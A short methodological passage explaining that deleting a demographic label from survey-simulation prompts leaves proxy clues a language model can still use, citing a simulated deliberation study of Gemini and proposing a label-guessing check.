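Deleting a label doesn't remove every clue to the group. Without the religion field, the statistical model still reproduced half of the differences between religious groups, using the remaining fields and people's answers. A language model might also infer someone's party from her views on abortion and taxes, or her background from the wording of a comment. In the simulated deliberation by Wali and Tayyab, most of Gemini's excessive shift remained after they removed the party label. A label swap can't detect reliance on these remaining clues, because there is no label left to swap. A researcher could instead ask the model to guess the missing label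 from the rest of the prompt. If it usually guesses correctly, deleting the label hid very little, although a correct guess doesn't prove that the model uses that information when it answers the survey.
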